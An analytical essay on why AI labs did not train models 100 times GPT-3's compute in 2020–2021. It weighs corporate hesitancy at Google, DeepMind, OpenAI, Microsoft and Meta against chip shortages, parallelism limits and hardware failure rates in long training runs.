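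Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter in a talk at Stanford University (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*), saying that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in AI when it published the transformer eight years earlier. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes the full answer, in which he said that Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute" and was also too scared to put chatbots in front of people because they say dumb things.

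Brin's statement is the clearest admission of training friction from anyone with authority over Google, and he separates it from the fear of releasing a product. He was talking about 2017 and the years after it, so his statement helps explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 first, but it is weaker evidence of what Google did once GPT-3 was public. He had also stepped down as president of Google's parent company in December 2019 and, though he stayed on its board, was no longer running the business in 2020 and 2021. Executives find it easier to admit mistakes they have since fixed, and Google had caught up with its competitors by the time he spoke.

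In another episode of Latent Space, Dean recalled writing a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". This supports Luan's general picture, and Dean had no start-up to promote. But fragmentation doesn't necessarily limit the largest run. A company with five teams training similar models wastes compute even if one of those models is as large as anyone could want. Combining five equal efforts would also make a run only five times larger, far short of 100 times.

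Google has published neither Dean's memo nor Shazeer's, so for now their contents are known only from what people remember writing or reading. Dean was Google's chief scientist when he spoke to Patel. He left the company in August 2026 after 27 years (Fortune, 2026) and may eventually be freer to say who opposed him.

Google's 2021 research suggests more interest in scale than the confessions do. LaMDA was a dense model with 137 billion parameters. Gwern Branwen, in *Google LaMDA LLM*, calls it the closest match to GPT-3 in design and capabilities, though Cottier had thought it probably performed worse than GPT-3. According to Branwen, Google's researchers used LaMDA as a standard test bed for work on scaling, and their papers describe a series of LaMDA models ranging from 2 million to 137 billion parameters.

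Outsiders had trouble seeing this work. Google did not let its researchers name LaMDA in their early papers or confirm that they had used it, so Branwen had to identify the models from their parameter counts. His index therefore weakens the argument he made in 2020 and 2021, because it shows that public silence from a company like Google was little evidence of what it was training.

### Reinforcement learning at DeepMind

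The credit marketplace belonged to Google Brain, so it cannot explain what happened at DeepMind. The Star describes DeepMind as more top-down. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, recalled having ample computing power for it. DeepMind's leaders could concentrate chips on a single project, so if the laboratory was slow with language models, the likely cause is their choice of projects.

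DeepMind had made its name with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score of how well it has done. The method suited games because a computer can play millions of matches and each has a clear result. In 2020 Branwen described DeepMind as committed to its own route to human-level AI, and later accounts mostly agree that language was a lower priority.

Luan told Unsupervised Learning that reinforcement learning was not enough by itself because DeepMind's early systems started from random settings and knew nothing about the world. A program like that can learn an Atari game, but it would take far too long to rediscover human language, or how to file a tax return, by trial and error. A language model gets most of that knowledge by imitating what people have written, and reinforcement learning can then build on it.

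Luan never says he worked at DeepMind, and he was judging a competitor's strategy several years later. His account is also more favourable to DeepMind than it first appears. He recalled that in 2020 he and some of the people around him already doubted that predicting text would be enough to reach human-level AI, because a model trained to imitate is not rewarded for discovering anything new. They expected somebody to combine language models with reinforcement learning, and by 2025 several laboratories had done so. If that is right, DeepMind's leaders had backed a method that the field turned out to need, but had started with it too early. An organisation that devotes its computing power to a promising alternative has made a research bet, and it would be a stretch to call that friction just because another bet succeeded sooner.

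The fullest recent history is *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Its publisher advertises "unprecedented access" to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Such access produces details that no outsider could get, but it also lets the subject explain his decisions after he knows how they turned out. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's book, calls DeepMind a latecomer to large language models. It describes Hassabis as moving from a hesitant, "blue sky" attitude to a new urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when he told people that "this is wartime".

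DeepMind was later in releasing language-model products than in training large models. It finished training Gopher within months of the GPT-3 paper and almost two years before ChatGPT. Fortune (2021), reporting on Gopher a year after its training ended, compared DeepMind with other companies that had already built very large language models, as if it had only just joined them. According to Geoffrey Irving, work on Gopher had begun before GPT-3 was public.

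The better evidence of slow scaling at DeepMind comes from the year after Gopher. DeepMind's next prominent language model, Chinchilla, published in March 2022, used about the same compute as Gopher. DeepMind had spent the time studying how to divide that compute between parameters and text. A laboratory in a hurry would have tried a training run five or ten times larger. But DeepMind found that Gopher was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on, and a larger run with the same approach would have repeated that mistake at greater expense.

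Antonoglou's later career complicates the idea that DeepMind simply favoured reinforcement learning. In Luan's account, language models lost out to everything else, but a few years later Antonoglou, a DeepMind veteran, felt that reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind was famous for, was losing out to language models. While working on Gemini, he came to think that Google was putting too little compute into the training that follows the main run. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, but they were unsure whether Google or DeepMind would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found a company.

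Dai also left, because he did not think he could get enough compute for his work on understanding images. Researchers who leave a large company often say that it gave their subject too few chips, and most of them will be right if the company has more ideas than chips. Some of those subjects later turn out to be important, and the researchers who championed them are the ones journalists and podcasters invite to explain what went wrong. Departing researchers would have made much the same complaint even if Google had allocated its chips as well as anyone could have in 2020.

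Judgments of DeepMind's leadership have also changed with the laboratory's performance. *Book Review* presents DeepMind as a latecomer that has returned to the front of the field. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman in August 2026 as part of a decline. Both the recovery and the decline are weak evidence about whether DeepMind should have trained a larger language model in 2021.

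### Why Meena and LaMDA stayed inside Google

The testimony about release is stronger, because people who disagree about much else give the same account. International Business Times, citing the *Journal*, says Google's executives refused to release Meena over concerns about safety and fairness. Dean gave Patel a consistent explanation. He said Google had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and many employees enjoyed talking to Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but it made things up and could say offensive things. Brin's remark about being too scared is a third account consistent with these.

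Google treated LaMDA with similar caution. It announced the model in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of people try a version in a test app. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it launched Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

These accounts don't show that Google failed to train a larger model. After refusing to release Meena, Google trained LaMDA with about three times Meena's compute, and then PaLM with more than 20 times Meena's compute. If fear of embarrassment had stopped Google from training bigger models, we would not expect those runs.

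Release friction can still discourage training by making it less profitable. The value of a run to a company can be written as

V = p × R + I − C

Here p is the probability that the company releases a product based on the model, R is what the product would earn, I is the model's value inside the company, and C is the cost of the run. In a hypothetical example, the run costs $50 million, the product would earn $200 million, and the model is worth $20 million for research and internal use. If the team sees a 50% chance of approval to release, the run has an expected net value of $70 million. If recent refusals have reduced that chance to 10%, the run has an expected loss of $10 million, and a sensible team would not propose it.

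The result changes if the model is valuable without a public release. If it is worth $60 million internally, the run makes a profit even if the company never releases anything. Google was probably closer to this case than a start-up, because it could use language models to improve search, translation and advertising, and its researchers could publish papers about models that nobody outside could try. That may be why it kept training larger models through two years of refusals. A run costing $500 million or more would have been much harder to justify by papers and small improvements to search, so release friction probably mattered more at the scale Jones had in mind than at PaLM's.

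Keeping the models private also made it harder for Google to find out what they were worth. Dean says the company failed to appreciate how people would use chatbots for tasks outside search, uses that he says people flocked to. Google's own employees chatted with Meena at lunch, but they were a small and unusual group. The caution about release therefore helped keep Google's estimate of the product's value low, which made a large training budget harder to justify, though this is an inference from Dean's account and not his own claim. He thought that taking time to improve the chatbots had been "actually not a bad path", and when he asked himself whether Google would like to have released one earlier, he answered "Maybe".

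The refusals also led people who knew how to build these systems to leave Google. Shazeer, who in Luan's opinion should have had half of the company's TPUs, left in 2021 with De Freitas, and the two founded Character.AI, which let the public talk to chatbots. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back, well over the $1 billion Jones had imagined for a 100-fold run. The price reflects what Google thought Shazeer was worth after ChatGPT.

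## OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's leaders believed in scaling, so doubt about it cannot explain why the company's next large model took so long. The *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, about 27 months after the GPT-3 paper. Jones had expected companies much less committed to scaling to do even larger runs within months.

OpenAI may have been waiting for money from its backer, Microsoft, or for a big enough machine, or it may have preferred to turn GPT-3 into products first. Documents and testimony from a lawsuit now allow rough dates for the money and the machine.

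### What OpenAI did with its first supercomputer

OpenAI built several products on GPT-3 without needing a bigger base model. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that writes computer code, and in January 2022 it gave its customers versions of GPT-3 that it had trained on human ratings to follow instructions.

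OpenAI also lost many of the people who had built GPT-3. Several of them founded Anthropic in early 2021, including Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out the scaling laws. David Luan, who had led engineering, went to Google at about the same time. Their departures must have made the next run harder to prepare, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how many months this added.

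Anthropic believed in scaling but had little money. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, as Jones put it, the whole sum would have paid for a run about 25 times larger, with nothing left for salaries or experiments. A second round raised $580 million in April 2022, too late to affect training runs in 2020 and 2021.

OpenAI was better equipped. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* collects Microsoft's public statements about the machines it built for OpenAI. The first had 10,000 V100s and trained GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 405 V100-years, so we can easily estimate how long larger runs would have taken on the same machine.

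| Size of run | Time on all 10,000 chips at GPT-3's rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15 days |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 5 months |
| 67 times GPT-3 (GPT-4, estimated) | 2.7 years |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 4 years |

OpenAI could have done a run ten times the size of GPT-3's on the existing machine, but a run on the scale of GPT-4 would have required a new one. These times assume that the machine did no other work and never broke down, but even with half the chips, a tenfold run that began in June 2020 would have finished the following spring. It would have cost about $50 million at Jones's price, or 5% of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before. There is no public sign that OpenAI tried it.

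Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI had no reason to hurry. In a comment under Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), a LessWrong post from the day after GPT-4's release, he wrote that until mid-2021 the company was "busy productizing, optimizing, launching, and had no genuine competition". He added that laboratories with comparable models kept them private, and that he had never heard anyone call Jurassic-1, the first rival model with a public API, noticeably better.

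The following year puzzled him more. He guessed that GPT-4's training had begun only around February 2022, yet GPT-4 seemed to him an obvious next step from GPT-3 that didn't contain three years of new ideas. He wondered whether OpenAI had wasted a lot of effort on a mixture-of-experts model that failed. Another commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI first had to build the systems that served GPT-3 to customers and a new supercomputer that could train models with 100 times GPT-3's compute.

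### Microsoft's refusals and its first billion

Most of what outsiders know about Microsoft's side of the story comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected his claims because he sued too late, without ruling on their merits. The verdict therefore does not resolve any questions about the funding.

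GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 documents from the case and cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Microsoft was also a defendant, so its executives had reason to emphasise in court how much risk the company had taken. Their emails from years earlier are better evidence of what they thought at the time.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in court that Microsoft first sold OpenAI cheap computing as a loss leader, hoping for a marketing benefit, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports. From 2016 OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

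Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* reports that in August 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a program that could play the video game *Dota 2*. OpenAI's computing costs for all of 2017 were about $30 million, according to testimony in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

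Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter". He thought the publicity would help Azure but refused to take a heavy loss for it. OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

Microsoft was refusing to subsidise a game-playing program, so the episode is weak evidence about its view of language models. It does show that the company judged a request of this size by weighing the loss against the publicity. On that basis, a 100-fold training run would have had little chance of approval.

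In June 2019, Scott admitted in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they competed at games (Scott, 2019). They had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, even though it already had the design. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

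Jones correctly counted Microsoft among the companies that could afford a 100-fold run. But a year before his post, the company's engineers had struggled with a model about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. They learned quickly, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 50 times as many parameters as BERT-large but only a tenth as many as GPT-3.

Scott's email also makes it harder to separate institutional friction from engineering limits. He wrote that Microsoft's deep learning teams were small and their ambitions had been constrained, so they would have to learn how to scale up even after he gave them more resources. Low ambition in earlier years had left the company short of skill, and it would still have lacked that skill if every executive had come to believe in scaling in July 2020.

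Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion that same month. According to GeekWire's account of Scott's testimony, they warned in their memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a customer whose demanding AI work would show Microsoft what infrastructure it needed. Gates preferred that Microsoft develop its own AI. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott had decided to invest because they found OpenAI's research on large language models more promising than other approaches.

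Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI's new for-profit arm, with an option to invest a second billion. The companies also agreed to develop supercomputing technology together. The 10,000-chip machine followed within six months.

Two of Microsoft's most senior executives had therefore made a large bet on language models ten months before OpenAI published GPT-3. This counts against Branwen's 2021 claim that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling. Still, spending $1 billion on several years of a laboratory's work is a much smaller commitment to scaling than spending it on a single training run.

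### Ten months to get the money, seventeen to build the model

OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating again by February 2021. Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and hoped they would be enthusiastic about investing more soon. The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March but did not disclose it until January 2023, so Branwen could not have known about it when he accused OpenAI later in 2021 of resting on its laurels.

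Work on GPT-4's infrastructure seems to have begun at about the same time. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, that it had spent the past two years rebuilding all its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure. *Microsoft delivers on OpenAI promises*, a Bloomberg report in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette from the same month, quotes Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, as saying that the company had started building the machine a "couple of years ago".

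| Date | Event | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion; work on the new machine and software begins at about this time | 10 |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 as a test run | about 21 |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training | 27 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests another $10 billion | 32 |

The decision-to-model lag is the time between an organisation's commitment to a much larger run and the finished model. OpenAI's lag was about 17 months, counting from the March 2021 deal. If Microsoft had agreed to invest on the day GPT-3 was published and the lag had been the same, GPT-4 would have been ready around the end of October 2021. By this estimate, waiting for the investment explains at most ten of the 27 months between GPT-3's publication and GPT-4's completion.

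The start date is uncertain because "two years" and a "couple of years" are round figures. If the work began in September 2020, the lag was 23 months and the money mattered less. But a bigger budget might have shortened the building work, in which case the money mattered more than the dates suggest.

Much of the 17 months went into work Microsoft and OpenAI had never done before. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft was not sure it could build a machine that large in Azure without breaking Azure. The new machine linked tens of thousands of A100s, and Microsoft had to change how it arranged its servers to prevent power cuts. Guthrie said the cost was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. That is close to Jones's estimate of $500 million for the chips of a 100-fold run, so Jones was about right on affordability.

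OpenAI then trained GPT-3.5 on the new system as a "test run", and found and fixed some bugs. It also fitted a curve to models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI explained that extensive tuning is not feasible for a model that large, so the training software has to behave predictably at every scale. A company in a greater hurry could have skipped the test run and risked a failed GPT-4 training run.

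Microsoft's reluctance could also count as friction, but at the company that paid for OpenAI's computing rather than at OpenAI itself. Nadella's testimony somewhat supports this view. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and its own AI teams had to give up scarce computing power.

A second machine at $500 million would have cost about 2.5% of Microsoft's annual capital spending, so the company could have afforded it. Either Microsoft lacked the chips and engineers, which would be a physical limit, or Nadella did not think a second machine was worth the money, which would be friction or just a sensible decision about an unproven technology. His reported testimony does not show which explanation is right.

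In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then a vice-president at the company. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before it would make its next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and built up its business with large companies.

OpenAI expected to pay for its next machine by selling software, which complicates Branwen's complaint that it had turned into a software business. The target cannot have delayed GPT-4, which finished training before Microsoft made that investment, but it may have delayed later models.

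Microsoft was still cautious about the arrangement in April 2022. In an internal email that GeekWire describes, Nadella worried that Microsoft would end up like IBM, its partner in the early 1980s. IBM built personal computers, but Microsoft, then a small supplier of their software, took most of the profit. This worry could make a backer hesitate to pay for larger models even if it fully believed in them.

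### Meta's chips and what it used them for

In January 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, disclosed that a research cluster it had designed in 2017 contained 22,000 V100 GPUs, more than twice as many as OpenAI's first supercomputer had. At the speed per GPU achieved in GPT-3's training, the whole cluster could have completed a run with 10 times GPT-3's compute in about ten weeks, and one with 100 times in 22 months. But the cluster was running about 35,000 jobs a day, so a single run of that size would have displaced many researchers' work, as at Google.

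Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, on 992 of the newer A100s. In peak speed, these equal about 2,500 V100s, or a ninth of the older cluster. Meta therefore probably had enough chips for a model of this size long before it released OPT-175B in May 2022, though the cluster's network and the team's skill may have been obstacles.

Outside the research laboratory, Meta had much less suitable equipment. Cyprus Mail's *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), a Reuters investigation based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people, found that Meta ran most of its AI on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, until 2022. It had also designed its own chip for running trained models, but by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs.

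Meta cancelled the large-scale rollout of its chip, which it had planned for 2022, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It then had to redesign its data centres, because the GPU clusters needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. The work added about $4 billion a quarter to Meta's capital spending, which is eight times the cost of the chips for Jones's 100-fold run.

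SemiAnalysis' *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice* harshly criticises the earlier decisions, arguing that GPUs would have been much cheaper over their lifetime even for Meta's smaller recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. If so, Meta stayed with CPUs because it misjudged their cost, which had little to do with whether executives believed in scaling language models. But staying with CPUs left the company without data centres that could house large GPU clusters when it finally wanted them.

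Meta's use of its new chips is the clearest evidence of its priorities. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in February 2023 that "basically all" of its AI capacity was going to advertising, feeds and short videos. Four sources told Reuters that Meta had not made generative AI products a priority until after ChatGPT's release. A Meta spokesperson replied that several teams had been building such products for more than a year, but confirmed that the work had sped up since then. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new top-level generative AI team the same month Li spoke.

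### What each explanation predicts

If doubt about scaling was the binding constraint, a rich company should produce a much larger model within a few months of changing its mind, and a laboratory that already believed in scaling should produce one as soon as it gets the money. Both should need a year or more if the constraint was building the machine and its software.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 17 months after Microsoft's second investment. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its first model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, 17 months after Zuckerberg's announcement. The match is a coincidence, since the first period ends when training finished and the second ends at publication. Meta may also have decided on that run well after it formed the team. But Meta had faster chips, published methods to draw on and a large GPU order already placed, and it still took far longer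 than Jones's forecast allowed.

Belief made more difference than money to how soon each company committed itself. OpenAI had secured the money for a much larger run ten months after the GPT-3 paper, although it depended on an outside investor. Meta could have paid for one from its own funds, but it did not make generative AI a priority until almost 33 months after the paper.

The tenfold run that neither company attempted is harder to explain. Both had enough V100s for it in 2020. Meta's low interest in language models would explain why it didn't attempt one, but OpenAI was interested. Perhaps OpenAI felt no pressure from competitors, as Branwen thought, or preferred to wait for the new machine. Its old training software may also have been unable to handle a run that large. OpenAI described GPT-4's run as "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards, which suggests that earlier runs had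 been much less stable.

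## Chips, clusters and training software

OpenAI and Meta each owned enough V100s for a run ten times the size of GPT-3's, but nobody owned enough for a run 100 times the size. If nobody could have assembled that many in 2020 or 2021 either, the lack of chips would have prevented the run Jones described even if institutions had no doubts about scaling.

### How many chips the run needed

A run 100 times larger than GPT-3's takes about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of chips it needs is

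n = C / (s × t)

where C is the training compute, s is the useful speed that each chip averages and t is the length of the run in seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so to finish in a year the whole machine has to average 10^18 useful operations a second.

Chips in a large cluster run far below their peak speed. OpenAI's V100s averaged about 25 teraflop/s each on GPT-3, a fifth of their peak. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 should take 288 V100-years instead of the 405 it had taken, which implies about 35 teraflop/s per chip.

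Most of these researchers worked at Nvidia, and they tested their software on the A100, which Nvidia had launched in May 2020. They ran a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s and measured 163 teraflop/s per chip, or 52% of the peak. This figure includes some repeated work, because the software saves memory by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them later. The recalculation raises the arithmetic from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so three-quarters of the 163, or about 122 teraflop/s, counts towards the total given by the 6ND rule.

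Google reported that its TPU v4 chips ran at 46% of their peak speed when training PaLM, counting only the necessary arithmetic. That is about 127 teraflop/s per chip.

| Chip and useful speed | Chips to finish in a year | In six months | In three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 at 25 teraflop/s | 40,500 | 81,000 | 162,000 |
| V100 at 35 teraflop/s | 28,800 | 57,600 | 115,000 |
| A100 at 122 teraflop/s | 8,200 | 16,300 | 33,000 |
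| TPU v4 at 127 teraflop/s | 7,900 | 15,800 | 32,000 |

A tenfold run needs a tenth as many chips in each case.

Meta's 22,000 V100s were less than a fifth of the number needed to finish in three months, even at the higher speed. Nvidia's 3,072 A100s would have taken 2.7 years. The 6,144 TPUs that trained PaLM would have taken just over 15 months, less than the 18 months estimated earlier for chips running at 40% of their peak. A company that wanted the model within months therefore needed a cluster several times larger than any of these.

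### Whether anyone could have bought them

Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* implied that Nvidia's data-centre sales were $500 million a quarter, which was too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $1.1 billion in the quarter to April 2020 and about $6.7 billion in the financial year to January 2021, though some of that came from networking equipment.

An order for 162,000 V100s, at $1.6 billion, would have equalled about a quarter of that year's revenue. One customer could hardly have taken so many chips in a few months without displacing most of Nvidia's other customers. An equivalent order of A100s would have been much smaller. If each cost between $10,000 and $15,000, the 33,000 chips needed would have cost $330 million to $490 million, or 5% to 7% of the year's revenue. Nvidia could probably have filled such an order, but not quickly, because the chip was new and other customers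 wanted it too. The version with 80 gigabytes of memory, which suits large models best, was still new when Narayanan and colleagues wrote in April 2021.

The best evidence of how long a large order took is Microsoft's second machine for OpenAI, which OpenAI was testing about a year after work began. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. At 122 teraflop/s each, those chips could complete a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's in about four months. So at least one customer obtained nearly enough chips during the shortage.

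The shortage hit small buyers harder. In 2022 Gwern expected the large companies' orders to use up factory capacity, leaving less for gamers and hobbyists. EleutherAI, which depended on a new cloud company's spare chips, had low priority, so its difficulties are weak evidence that Microsoft or Meta could not have bought more. Buying more would have been harder if several companies had placed such orders at once, as Jones warned.

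Google did not have to compete for Nvidia's chips, but its TPUs also improved during this period. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) gives peak speeds of 122 teraflop/s for the TPU v3 and 275 for the v4, a ratio of about 2.25. In practice, its developers had measured a speed-up of only about 1.7 times, on a very small model. Dividing PaLM's speed per chip by each ratio gives 56 to 74 teraflop/s for a TPU v3, so a 100-fold run in three months would have needed 54,000 to 71,000 of them, compared with the 4,096 that DeepMind used to train Gopher.

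Google installs TPUs in pods, large blocks of chips with their own fast network. It would have needed many more pods than it used for any published model of the time. It could decide for itself how many to build, but an outside manufacturer had to make the chips.

### Why a larger model is harder to train

Training on ten times as many chips makes a run less than ten times faster, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A large model also does not fit on one chip.

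Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out how much memory training takes. With the usual method, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. That makes 16 bytes per parameter:

- GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 gigabytes, most of the 32 on a large V100.
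- GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of at least 88 V100s.
- A model with ten times GPT-3's parameters needs 28 terabytes, or at least 875 V100s.

These figures exclude the intermediate results that the model produces as it processes text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these results can take up about another 60 gigabytes, even after the software has discarded most of them.

Data parallelism is one of three main ways to divide the work of training a model across many chips. Each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the copies average their gradients after each batch. This is simple, but the number of copies cannot exceed the number of text sequences in a batch.

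Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model between chips. The chips then combine their results twice on the way forward through each layer and twice on the way back. This works well within a server, where the links are fast, but poorly between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a model with 40 billion parameters across two servers with Nvidia's earlier software, each V100 ran at about 5 teraflop/s, less than 5% of its peak. At that speed, a run with 100 times GPT-3's training compute would have needed about 200,000 V100s for a year.

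Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. The groups pass less data between them, so it suits the slower links between servers. But the later stations wait while the first pieces of a batch work their way down the line, and the earlier ones wait while the last pieces finish. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time as a fraction of the working time:

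idle fraction = (p − 1) / m

Here p is the number of stations, and each copy of the model splits its share of the batch into m pieces.

The trillion-parameter model used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server and a pipeline of 64 stations, so one copy occupied 512 chips. The full 3,072 chips held six copies, which shared batches of 3,072 sequences. If each piece is one sequence, every copy processes 512 pieces per batch and the idle fraction is 63/512, or 12%. The researchers also devised a schedule that gives each station several smaller sets of layers, which reduces the waiting but requires more communication.

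Suppose a company uses the same layout on ten times as many chips, close to the number needed for a three-month run. It then has 60 copies of the model, and each gets 51 sequences from each batch. The ratio of waiting time to working time rises to 63/51, so the chips wait longer than they work. The company can restore the old efficiency by making the batches ten times larger, but the model learns less from each sequence once batches pass a certain size. It could also rearrange the layout, though Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of methods could halve the speed even with fast links between servers.

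Jones was right to worry about networking, because the 3,072-chip test already needed 13 terabytes a second of effective bandwidth just to average gradients between copies of the model.

### How quickly the software improved

The first version of Nvidia's training software, described in *Megatron-LM* (2019), trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs at a combined 15.1 petaflop/s. It relied on tensor parallelism, so it struggled with larger models that had to span several servers.

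Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft tackled the memory problem with a method called ZeRO. Ordinary data parallelism stores the same 16 bytes per parameter in every copy of the model. ZeRO divides this data between the chips, which send one another the parts they need. Dividing the running averages and the precise copy cuts the memory per chip to about a quarter, and dividing the gradients as well cuts it to about an eighth. If the parameters are also divided, the saving grows with the number of chips, but communication rises by 50%.

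With all three steps, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 V100s. Rajbhandari and colleagues warned that training it could still take more than a year, because ZeRO reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. They had tested only the first two steps, which were enough to run models of over 100 billion parameters on 400 V100s at 38 teraflop/s per chip, more than ten times faster than existing software could at that size. Microsoft distributed the method in DeepSpeed, a free software library, and planned to release the tested parts by the end of May 2020, just as the GPT-3 paper came out.

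Another company could therefore get software for a GPT-3-sized model almost immediately, but using it on a much larger cluster was harder. Narayanan and colleagues tested the full version of ZeRO on a model of GPT-3's size and estimated that training would take 74 days on 768 A100s. Doubling the number of chips with the same batch size saved no time, because the extra communication between chips cancelled the gain. With their combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, doubling the chips cut the time from 43 days to 23. They did not test ZeRO together with tensor parallelism, which might have narrowed the difference.

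They also projected how long the trillion-parameter model would take to train on 450 billion tokens. Because of the recalculated results, the time is

t = 8 × N × D / (n × X)

where X is the measured speed per chip, including the repeated work. For 3,072 chips at 163 teraflop/s, this gives 84 days. By the 6ND rule the run would have used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8.6 times GPT-3's compute. In April 2021, then, researchers at the world's main supplier of AI chips had published a method for a run of nearly ten times GPT-3's size, tested it at full scale for short periods, and called the time practical. It was still a projection, and it assumed that the machine would run for 84 days without interruption.

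### What went wrong in long runs

Meta's attempt to copy GPT-3 shows how far a real run could fall short of that assumption. The company published the logbook its engineers kept while training the model, OPT-175B. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, along with an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The team removed over 100 servers from the job. For each manual restart, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, then resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

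At its best speed of 147 teraflop/s per chip, the cluster would have finished the training computation in about 33 days. The run lasted about two months, so failures, restarts and slower periods accounted for nearly half the time. With the same overhead, Nvidia's projected 84-day run would take about five months.

The failure rate rises in proportion to the number of chips. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which describes the later model Falcon-180B, points out that one day on 4,096 A100s adds up to more than 11 years of use. Falcon-180B's developers traced most of their hardware failures to corrupted memory in the chips, which did not always trigger an error message. The table extrapolates the failure rates of three runs to 33,000 chips.

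| Run | Chips | Failures | Chip-hours per failure | Expected gap between failures on 33,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 105 in two months | 14,000 | 25 minutes |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 32,000 to 65,000 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 | 419 in 54 days | 50,000 | 1.5 hours |

The BLOOM figures come from *BLOOM* (2022) and count only GPU failures, so they make the run look somewhat more reliable than it was. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours and had spare machines ready, so it lost little time to failures. On 33,000 chips with OPT-175B's failure rate, the same routine would have been useless because, if failures came at random, the run would have had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of going three hours without one.

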